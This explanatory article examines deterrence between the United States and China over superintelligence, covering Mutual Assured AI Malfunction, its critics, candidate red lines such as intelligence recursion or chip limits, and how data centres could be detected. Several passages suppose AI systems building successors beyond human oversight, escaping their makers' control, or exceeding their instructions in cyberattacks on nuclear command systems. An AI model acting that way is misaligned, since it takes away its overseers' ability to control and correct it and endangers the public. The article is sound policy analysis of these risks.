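# Red lines and escalation ladders in AI competition: how they are set, communicated and kept

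## What red lines and escalation ladders are, and why AI raised the question

In relations between states, a red line is an act that one state has told another it will answer with a damaging response. An escalation ladder is a list of such responses, ordered from mild to severe, that the state may work through one at a time. Each response is called a rung. Both ideas belong to the theory of deterrence, which deals with discouraging an act before anyone commits it. Strategists worked out most of that theory during the Cold War, with nuclear weapons in mind. Since 2025, researchers, mostly at American institutes, have debated whether the United States and China could use the same tools on each other's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) projects.

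### The basic terms

Electricity billing has a simple red line and escalation ladder. The due date is the line. A customer who misses it gets a reminder, then a late fee, then a disconnection, an order that leaves time to pay at every step. The fee is deterrence by punishment, because the customer can still run the heating without paying, but doing so costs more than it saves. A prepayment meter, which stops the current when the credit runs out, is deterrence by denial, because it makes an attempt to use electricity without paying likely to fail. The supplier also keeps serving everyone who pays. This is assurance, the promise that whoever stays behind the line will not be harmed. If the supplier cut off customers who paid as well as those who didn't, customers would have less reason to pay on time.

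The Cuban Missile Crisis had the same parts at a very different scale. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned publicly that the United States would not accept offensive Soviet missiles in Cuba. In October American spy planes photographed the launch sites. Kennedy started low on the ladder, with a naval blockade, and held air strikes and an invasion in reserve. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, and Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev had decided on the deployment months before Kennedy drew the red line, so the line failed to prevent it, but the escalation ladder and the assurance got the missiles removed.

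The Modern War Institute at West Point uses a stronger definition, in which a red line is an unequivocal threat to respond with full force if the line is crossed. Its examples are Barack Obama's line over Syria's chemical weapons and Benjamin Netanyahu's over Iran's nuclear programme. But a red line doesn't have to threaten full force, and responding that way would leave no room for an escalation ladder.

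A little arithmetic shows how the pieces fit. Schaub (2009), a theorist of coercion, states the condition for success: the threat must push the expected value of defiance below the expected value of compliance. Suppose the forbidden act succeeds with probability *p* and is then worth *G*. If it fails, the state is left with *L*. Either way it pays a penalty *C*, and if it holds back it has *V*. Deterrence works when

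*pG* + (1 − *p*)*L* − *C* < *V*.

Denial lowers *p*, punishment raises *C*, and assurance keeps *V* from falling. A threat without assurance can be ineffective because a state that expects harm whatever it does has little reason to comply.

### Why a rival's AI project might alarm a state

States tolerate most new technologies that their rivals acquire. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be an exception, for two reasons that people tend to treat as one.

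One reason AI raised the question is the fear of a decisive advantage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describe this as a position of strength that even nuclear-armed adversaries could not seriously resist. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers would design and field new weapons faster than anyone else, and might find a way around nuclear deterrence altogether. In their account, a lead of a few months becomes dangerous through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and build their successors. They cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year, a pace at which a rival six months behind would be five years of research behind.

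Assurance is particularly difficult here. In a later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it held such an advantage, because the usual means of international pressure would no longer work on it.

The other fear is that the rival loses control of its own system. During a recursion, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, AI systems would be largely free to design their successors with little human oversight, and the resulting systems might be under nobody's control. This fear does not depend on the rival's intentions. A friendly government with a careless project is as frightening as a hostile one, so even allies would have grounds for alarm, and a promise of peaceful use would not reassure them.

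There are decent reasons to doubt that the leading state would gain a decisive advantage. Delaney notes that states can isolate nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal could easily leave dozens of warheads ready for launch. Wildeford and Delaney add that a lagging state could steal the leader's model. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American policy research institute RAND, expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, through a thousand incremental steps and unevenly across fields, with no single moment when one side gains hegemony. Nobody has yet seen recursive self-improvement run its course, so everyone is extrapolating. These doubts do little to reduce the fear of losing control of AI.

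It is harder to establish what the two governments themselves believe. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported, citing four people who attended the US-China talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, that the Chinese delegation had dismissed runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the conversation to American export controls. In November 2024 the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the agreement included no response to a breach. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026 with its capacity for cyberattack, and officials began exploring an emergency channel. Washington announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department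 under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that he doubts China was ever as indifferent as it sounded. He said many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair" by Mythos.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The part that drew the most attention proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable the projects behind them, through means ranging from covert interference to open physical attack. The other two parts covered national competitiveness and stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities.

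The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower dared strike first because the other would survive to strike back. Hendrycks and Schmidt emphasised the parallel in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, noting that the American monopoly on the bomb lasted only about four years before the balance of terror set in. The parallel is loose, because a state under MAD threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state under MAIM threatens to act before a rival finishes its project. Hendrycks and Khoja liken this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace held because neither side could get away with a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they meant the comparison as a teaching aid and that the case for MAIM rests on features of AI.

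Delaney gives the clearest account of the premises. He casts the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, while noting that the logic runs just as well with the roles reversed or with Russia in China's place:

- China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney puts this at about 70 per cent.
- Given that expectation, China sabotages American projects, with enough effect to delay American AI by at least six months. He puts this at about 60 per cent.
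- Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Again about 60 per cent.

Multiplied together, these figures come to roughly 25 per cent. They are one analyst's judgement. Delaney concludes from the premises that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, but the 25 per cent applies to a weaker claim, a slowdown of six months or more. The middle premise also covers only attacks that happen. If Washington held back only because it expected sabotage, the premise would be false even though deterrence had worked.

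Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made two claims, and much of the early quarrel came from confusing them. The descriptive claim is that mutual sabotage is already the default. They argue that states have the motive, and that they have the means because frontier AI depends on a few huge data centres, fragile chip supply chains and companies with lax security. If that is right, MAIM holds whether or not states adopt it, just as the superpowers were vulnerable to nuclear attack once both had large arsenals. The normative claim is that states should uphold this condition and improve it by clarifying their red lines and escalation ladders, letting rivals verify what they are doing, and not shielding their AI projects so heavily that a rival panics.

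A reader can accept the descriptive claim without the normative one, or the reverse. Someone who believes that China would strike may conclude that the United States should bury its data centres and threaten massive retaliation, which Wildeford and Delaney set out as a risky but plausible alternative. Someone who thinks the default is a plain race may still want to build mutual vulnerability on purpose. The two claims also need different evidence, since the descriptive one is a forecast of how governments will behave. To judge the normative one, Delaney compares three outcomes: a MAIM crisis that ends in nuclear war, a negotiated joint slowdown, and an uninterrupted American race. The ranking depends on questions that strategic theory does not settle, namely how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with or without extra time, and how one feels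 about a future shared with the Chinese government.

### The critics and the seven conditions

In an early reply, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that the threat was not credible and that the watchfulness it demanded could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examined the features that made nuclear deterrence work and found none clearly present in AI. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither country could watch the other's progress well enough to avoid both false alarms and missed ones. His article was a guest piece in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which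 has long warned of the dangers of superintelligence, concluded in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would delay a determined rival but not stop it.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that many of these complaints are about racing to superintelligence, because bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards conflict with or without MAIM. That is a fair reply to critics who blame MAIM for creating the danger. It supports the normative claim less well, because a critic can accept that a race tempts states to strike and still deny that announcing the strikes in advance makes anyone safer.

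By 2026 some of the critics had offered alternatives. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure in case the promise fails. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise puts resilience first (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans in all areas). Both plans fundamentally conflict with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying exposed to attack. Others have joined the debate in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House and RAND collection of commissioned papers on how the race could upset international stability.

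Of all the critics, Abecassis did most to break the problem into parts. Drawing on works such as Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, he compiled a checklist of what successful deterrence requires:

1. The rival cannot commit the unwanted act without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the deterring state is able to carry out its threat.
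5. The rival believes that it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs the net gain that the rival expects.
7. The rival's decisions respond to costs and benefits at all.

The size of the prize undermines the sixth condition most. Rehman and his colleagues observed that a state which halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival has sabotaged. Setting *L* equal to *V* in the inequality above reduces the condition for deterrence to *p*(*G* − *V*) < *C*. If winning is worth 100 units more than holding back, and defiance carries an extra penalty of 5, sabotage has to push the chance of success below 5 per cent to deter the state. With no extra penalty, any chance of success is worth taking. Real leaders are more cautious than this formula implies, as Abecassis grants, and the prospect of losing an enormous investment might put them off. Hendrycks and Khoja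 add that threats can be useful even against a state that races on, because it must spend heavily on protection and may choose less dangerous methods.

The third condition is in dispute. Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise lines stated in advance. They point out that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. The generals have not specified how destructive it would have to be, yet rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold, and nobody has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack. Abecassis's own example, Taiwan, partly supports them. The United States is deliberately vague about whether it would fight for the island, but everyone would recognize a large-scale invasion. A state can be quite vague about its response if the forbidden act is unmistakable. With AI, as with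 cyberattacks, the forbidden act itself is vaguely defined. Although a national blackout would be obvious, a rival's progress in AI may not be, and Abecassis considers the lack of clear lines that outsiders can monitor to be MAIM's main defect.

Assurance is not one of the seven, although Abecassis mentions it at the end of his essay as a subject for further research. It arguably should be the eighth, because a state gains nothing by stopping at a line if it still expects its rival to cross that line.

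## What a red line could prohibit

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence could forbid the finished capability, the research that leads to it, the chips and data centres used for that research, or only certain uses of AI. It could also leave AI projects alone and forbid attacks on them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang took the intelligence recursion as their main example, and much of the dispute over MAIM is about whether that is the right thing to prohibit.

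### Five kinds of line

Governments faced a similar choice over Iran's nuclear programme. In a 2016 article for Strategic Studies Quarterly, the political scientist James Lebovic compared several places to draw the line. The latest possible line was a nuclear test, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Waiting for a test also avoids accusing countries such as Japan, which holds fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb) but hasn't decided to build a weapon. But before testing, Iran could have hidden and dispersed so much enriched uranium that an attacker would have had too many targets. In 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu drew his line earlier, at enough medium-enriched uranium for one bomb. Some hawkish critics of American policy preferred to judge by signs of bad intent, such as North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Lebovic warns that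 outsiders easily read too much into such signs and exaggerate a threat, as American intelligence did with Iraq's weapons in 2002.

Israel also had a practical reason to want an early line. Its air force was less able than America's to refuel in flight and destroy deep bunkers, so Iran's programme would move out of its reach sooner. In AI, the side with the weaker means of sabotage would likewise need the earlier line.

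A red line set early gives more warning but gives up more of AI's benefits. The five kinds of line that people have suggested for AI differ mainly in how they balance the two.

| Kind of line | What it forbids | What it still allows | Warning it leaves | Benefits it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Having a system with a named capability, such as expert-level virology | All AI below that level | Little, since the capability may exist before anyone tests for it | Civilian uses of the same capability, such as vaccine research |
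| Activity | Intelligence recursion | AI research in which people still take part | Days to years, depending on how fast a recursion runs | The faster progress that full automation might bring |
| Input | Advanced chip production, concentrated computing power or training runs above a set size | Smaller models and ordinary computing | Potentially years, since factories and data centres come first | Many benefits of advanced AI, at least for a time |
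| Use | Letting AI decide on nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems on its own | Developing any AI at all | None about a rival's progress | A little military speed |
| Sabotage | Attacking another state's AI project | Developing any AI at all | None about a rival's progress | The threat on which MAIM rests |

A result line is the most obvious choice, because it prohibits the capabilities that people fear. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists such capabilities in its appendix, including highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Abecassis of MIRI explains why these capabilities make awkward lines. AI progress is general, so a company that sets out to build the best programming model will probably also end up with a better AI researcher. Developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities.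 They can also extend a model's abilities long after its main training, by training it further or giving it tools. A company could therefore cross a result line by accident. The threat of punishment might make it more careful, but it can't deliberately stop before a line it doesn't know it is approaching.

In a reply to Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* pointed out that the gap between two countries' AI capabilities endangers a state more than the absolute level does. If both countries' AI reaches expert-level virology in the same month, neither gains much advantage over the other. But a red line based on the gap would be strange, because a country could trigger it simply by falling behind.

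### Lines of kind and lines of degree

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of which limits hold. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station stood out, and each person could expect the other to notice that, even though it had no special merit as a meeting place.

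Schelling thought that enemies in war who cannot negotiate tend to settle on limits that both can see without discussion, such as a river, a border or the non-use of a whole class of weapon. His example in *Arms and Influence* (1966) was poison gas. "No gas" is simple, while "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom, and two enemies are unlikely to arrive separately at the same answers.

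A line that bans a kind of action, rather than an amount of it, is also easier to defend once someone tests it. If the limit is a hundred gas shells, the hundred-and-first looks much like the hundredth, and a side that overlooks it will find it just as easy to overlook the next. Under a complete ban, everyone can see from the first shell that the rule no longer holds.

Salami tactics exploit lines of degree by advancing in steps that are each too small to justify a response. Schelling compared them to a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades about, and before long its parents are calling to it not to swim out of sight.

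Suppose a state would lose 100 units if its rival took the whole salami, and 10 units, mostly from the risk of war, if it responded. It would much rather respond than lose everything. But if the rival cuts the salami into 20 equal slices, the state loses only 5 units with each one, which is less than it would lose by responding. If the total loss is *H* and the loss from responding is *R*, a rival who cuts more than *H*/*R* equal slices can take them all, provided that the state judges each slice by itself. The state can escape this by treating one slice as a decision about all the rest. At the eighth slice, 13 remain, worth 65 units, so a response that would prevent their loss is well worth losing 10 units. The state then needs a reason, convincing to its rival as well as to itself, why the eighth slice differs from the seventh, and a line of kind supplies that reason.

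By this standard, a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is a good red line and a ban on training runs above a certain size is a poor one. The recursion line is harder to classify.

### How states get round a line

*Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), by the political scientist Dan Altman, defines a fait accompli as a limited gain that a state takes without permission, hoping that its adversary will relent rather than escalate. Altman illustrates this with an armed robber who wants a man's wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take it, demand it at gunpoint, or grab it and bet that the man won't fight to get it back. The last option is a fait accompli, and it is roughly what Russia did with Crimea in 2014.

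*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) argues that crises are often contests in which one side sets red lines and the other looks for ways to advance without crossing them. The Berlin blockade is one of its two main cases. In 1948 the Soviet Union closed the land routes to West Berlin without firing a shot. The Western powers flew supplies over the blockade, and the Soviet Union then had to either shoot down aircraft or let the blockade fail.

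Altman finds four weaknesses that let states get round a line, and each has a likely counterpart in AI:

- The line is arbitrary, so a small step across it seems to change nothing. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That may do for a regulator, but a state could hardly go to war over the difference between that number and one slightly larger.
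- The line is imprecise, so the two sides can read it differently. In 1962 Kennedy warned against "offensive" missiles in Cuba, and Soviet officials described the missiles they sent as defensive. "Fully autonomous" research leaves similar room for argument.
- The line is incomplete, so the rival can reach the same goal by another route. Lebovic notes that a larger stock of Iranian uranium enriched to 20 per cent was no more dangerous than more centrifuges making low-enriched uranium. A cap on training runs would likewise leave developers free to improve a model after training.
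- The line is hard to verify, so the rival can cross it unseen. This is a subject in itself, and AI is worse placed than most technologies.

Altman's evidence comes from land grabs. Two-thirds of those since 1918 targeted a grey area, either an ambiguous stretch of border or an island between two countries. States seized islands 36 times in that period, and only the Falklands seizure led to war. These figures support the claim that vague lines invite small advances and that small advances usually go unpunished. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a land grab takes something from a particular victim on a particular day, and the victim notices. AI progress goes on every day and takes nothing directly from anyone, so a grey area in an AI red line is probably even easier to exploit.

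Altman also warns that a clear statement of policy will not solve every problem. He prefers tripwires, meaning troops stationed where the rival cannot advance without attacking them, as in West Berlin. AI has no obvious equivalent. The closest might be foreign inspectors inside a data centre, because expelling them would be a single, unmistakable act.

### Dating the recursion

Abecassis expected salami tactics to defeat the recursion line, because the help that AI gives to AI researchers increases smoothly. Wildeford and Delaney raised the same objection when they asked how much American progress China should treat as too much. One can try to date the crossing of the line using the AI companies' own figures for 2026.

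On paper, the recursion line is a line of kind, since Hendrycks and Khoja contrast fully autonomous research with the AI-assisted research of today. Hendrycks's own example is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing the research by themselves. In practice there are many steps between an assistant and a fleet, and the companies have been taking them in public:

- In May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its software. The figure was in the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).
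- In August 2026 Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic published these figures in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. People still supervised the work, and the company used its own models to make the ratings.
- On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction.
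- OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

On the strict definition, neither company has crossed the line, because by their own accounts people still supervise the work and choose its direction. But a government that wanted to declare a breach could make a case for any of the dates in 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". A Chinese official could treat that as an admission, and an American official could respond by citing OpenAI's assurance from the same month that "people still set our research priorities".

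Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose by about four percentage points a month between February and August. No single month's rise would have looked like a reason to risk a war. At that rate, the share would pass one half in about February 2027, though there is little reason to expect the rate to stay constant.

The word "fully" creates a further problem by leaving a loophole. A company whose AI led 99 per cent of the research could keep a few people on to approve the plans and accurately say that the process was not fully autonomous. Dropping "fully" closes that loophole but makes the red line on recursion a matter of degree, so someone has to choose a percentage and a way to measure it. Anthropic rates who led the work, while OpenAI describes tasks by how long they would take a person. A foreign government would have to convert one measure into the other, using figures that the companies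 compiled about themselves.

A red line that requires human approval might hold better. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Approval is a definite event, but it is easy to fake. A manager could sign whatever the system proposes, and governments would then dispute what counts as approval. Even so, two governments could argue about a signature more easily than about a percentage.

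### The case for drawing the line earlier

Abecassis also objects that a state that waits for its rival to deploy automated researchers would be acting at nearly the last possible moment. This second objection to the recursion line would stand even if everyone agreed on the definition. He worries that little separates a use everyone accepts, such as AI that writes software on its own, from a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

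How much this matters depends on breakout time, the time between crossing a line and gaining an advantage that can no longer be undone. A line is useful only if that time is longer than the deterring state needs to notice the crossing, decide what to do and do it. If this takes ten weeks, the state has time to respond to a recursion that needs a year to produce superintelligence, but not to one that needs six weeks. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran made the same calculation and aimed for a breakout time of a year.

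Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, going from recursion to superintelligence would take months to years. But these are projections of something that has never happened, and a state planning for its own survival would probably prepare for the shorter end of the range.

Abecassis would instead draw the line at the inputs, either the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier AI needs. In an earlier and more drastic proposal, a 2023 article for TIME, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Both proposals assume that outsiders can watch some earlier stage of a project, and that stopping it there prevents superintelligence. Outsiders could then have years of warning.

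An input line would block far more useful work than a recursion line. Abecassis acknowledges that he aims to forestall advanced AI altogether and that this would delay some of its benefits. A limit on chips could also restrict hospitals and weather services that use the same chips as AI laboratories, and it would treat careful projects the same as reckless ones. A recursion line is more selective and, unlike an input line, gives a rival a reason to choose safer methods.

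Input lines also have two of the weaknesses Altman identifies. First, any particular quantity of chips is arbitrary, and researchers get more out of the same hardware as they find better algorithms, so a limit that was strict one year may be loose the next. Second, many of the chips and data centres already exist, so a tight limit on computing power in 2026 would require companies to switch off machines they have already paid for. Schelling called making a rival stop or undo something compellence, and he considered it harder than deterrence.

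The two camps disagree mostly about which line should come first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that recursion might turn out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a line. In that case, they say, the inspection arrangements that MAIM promotes would help states commit to earlier lines with wider margins. Abecassis wants the early line first because he doubts that anyone could enforce the late one. Which order is better depends on how fast a recursion would run. If it takes years, states can begin with the recursion line and tighten it. If it takes weeks, they would have to agree on hardware limits before the danger was obvious to everyone, which is when such limits are hardest to win support for.

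### How precise a line has to be

Hendrycks and Khoja's more basic answer to these complaints is that a line can work without being precise. Besides the cyber deterrence example, they point to the law, which constrains people even though it relies on loose terms such as "reasonable". They consider tax law, which mostly avoids such terms, unusually fragile. But they think a threat to sabotage any project that reaches "AGI" would be too vague to shape anyone's expectations. They propose that states start with somewhat ambiguous lines and clarify them in continuing talks. If the talks fail, the rival would learn from early and mild acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

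The legal comparison is weak. "Reasonable" works in a courtroom because a judge decides what it means and both parties have to accept the ruling. When two states disagree about whether research was "fully autonomous", each decides for itself. Using mild sabotage to clarify a line is also risky, because a rival that believes it has stayed on the permitted side will see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

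Lebovic describes the drawbacks of a precise red line. It tells a rival how far it can safely go, so the rival can move right up to the line. The state that drew it may also feel obliged to act just to protect its credibility. Vagueness does not always prevent this second problem. When Obama warned Syria in 2012 against using chemical weapons, he did not specify what amount would cross the line, how certain the evidence had to be or how the United States would respond. Critics still accused him of undermining American credibility when he did not respond forcefully.

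As with Taiwan, it matters whether a red line is vague about the prohibited act or about the response. In his warning over Cuba, Kennedy was fairly specific about the act, mentioning ground-to-ground missiles, but said of the response only that "the gravest issues would arise". Similarly, an armed attack on one member triggers the North Atlantic Treaty, but each of the others chooses what action to take. Keeping the response open leaves room for an escalation ladder, but if the act is vague, a rival can advance in small steps without clearly crossing the line.

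That distinction also limits what we can conclude from the cyber example. A vague threat may well have discouraged attacks that would black out a country, but it has not stopped states from breaking into each other's networks year after year, well below the level that would bring a military response. Vague lines seem to deter extreme acts but not intermediate ones. A vague line would therefore be good enough if a decisive advantage in AI came from one spectacular act, but it might never apply if the advantage accumulated gradually.

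Lebovic is sceptical of the search for the right threshold. Japan and South Korea have more developed nuclear infrastructure than Iran, but nobody threatens to bomb them, because governments judge intentions first and then choose what to measure. Technical disputes over Iran's centrifuges were often really disagreements about what Iran wanted. The same is probably true of AI. Washington would react very differently to 26 per cent automated research in Beijing than in London. The exception is the fear of losing control of AI, for which a technical threshold makes more sense.

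### Lines on nuclear use

Rules about use avoid most of these difficulties because they don't restrict research or hardware. In September 2026, shortly before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, two participants in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University published proposals for such rules. The Reuters report *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, carried by The Straits Times, describes the proposals.

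Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on a rival country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or on its strategically important infrastructure. She is concerned about accidents. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall into someone else's hands. The country under attack might be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered the strike, and might have only minutes to decide how to respond.

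Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems. He would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because otherwise both could use the phrase while allowing their machines very different levels of autonomy.

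An officer who studies the evidence and selects each target is in control, but on a generous reading, so is an officer who has ten seconds to veto a decision that a machine has already made. A useful definition of human control would have to specify how much time and information the human gets, and whether the system needs the human's approval to act or acts unless the human objects.

Of the proposed red lines, this is the easiest for both governments to accept. They agreed on its core in 2024, and Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control. "No AI in the launch decision" is as clear as "no gas", at least as a statement of principle. It also requires neither side to slow its AI industry, which matters because Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and Beijing suspects that American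 technology controls are meant to preserve American dominance. Even so, neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings-Tsinghua proposals.

Governments give up little by agreeing to such a line because it covers so little. A laboratory could build superintelligence without approaching it. Sisson's rule concerns who starts a cyberattack, so a general could order an attack on nuclear command systems without breaking it, although that attack might be just as dangerous. Neither proposal, as Reuters reported them, includes a penalty for a breach. Until one government tells the other how it would respond to a breach, these are shared rules more than red lines. They could still prevent an accidental war, which is their main purpose.

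### A line against sabotage

The last candidate, Mazarr's proposed pledge not to attack a rival's AI progress, would protect AI projects instead of restricting them. It has an advantage over the other lines because many people already recognise it. As Wildeford and Delaney observe, the world treats training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. This is a problem for MAIM, because a state that used force to uphold the blurry recursion line would have to cross a much clearer one. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments come to see a bid for superintelligence as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. Norms do change, but a state that struck before they had changed would look like the aggressor.

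The line is clear only for physical force. Altman's theory that states try to advance without attacking assumes that they are reluctant to use force first. A review in South Asian Voices objects that the theory fails for India and Pakistan, because both are willing to use force when an opportunity arises. Similarly, intrusions are routine in cyberspace, so a ban on sabotage there would have little existing restraint to build on. The ban would also be hard to word. One *Superintelligence Strategy* co-author, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, counts the theft of a rival's model as arguably a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries, but most governments would call it espionage and continue to do it.

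A ban on sabotage alone would also favour whoever is ahead, because it would protect the leader's project and take away one of the few ways the other state has of slowing it. The weaker side would presumably want something in return, most obviously a limit on recursion. Each side would then promise to leave the other's AI projects alone as long as they stayed behind the recursion line. That promise would assure each side that it would not be sabotaged if it complied, which a threat alone does not do. The two sides would still face the problem of dating the start of recursion, because each would need to know when the other's promise had lapsed.

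## Detecting that a line has been crossed

A government that wants to enforce a red line has to gather evidence about its rival's project, interpret it, decide whether the rival has crossed the line, and respond while a response can still help. Evidence about buildings and chips is fairly easy to gather, but a red line on intelligence recursion concerns the research done inside those buildings, which is much harder to observe.

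### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and have to get rid of the heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most AI computing.) A 10-megawatt site runs about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. When Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images, it found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below. The 10-megawatt estimate rests on that one test, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

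Electricity records also reveal large sites, if the local utility cooperates. A data centre draws roughly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do the same, so a steady load is only a reason to look more closely.

New chips are the easiest thing to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could in principle follow every new chip from the factory to the data centre. Chips already sold are harder to trace. The research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace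 many of the others too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over many small sites. Each of those sites would be harder to find than one large one.

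### What they cannot see

A government that counts a rival's chips can work out how much computing the rival could do, but not what the rival is doing or how well it is going. Arms control inspectors rarely had this problem. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, they could tell one type of missile from another by measuring the neutrons each gave off, and any trained expert could check the reading. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nobody has a comparable measurement for the dangers inside an AI model. Researchers are trying to reverse-engineer models into parts that people can understand, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

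Arnold's article in AI Frontiers divides the difficulty into four problems:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much, and they leave no trace on a satellite image. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that it had surprised them.
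- Progress may come in bursts. A laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before foreign intelligence services understood what had happened.
- Many organisations do the work, often at several sites each. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories at the frontier. He thinks that China has the easier job, because security at those laboratories is lax and Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate, although many Chinese companies publish their models.
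- Spying can itself cause a crisis. It is difficult to watch a rival's research closely without learning how to copy it, so the rival may treat the spying as theft.

Arnold worries about both false positives and false negatives. In his example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. In his example of a false negative, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China gets superintelligence first.

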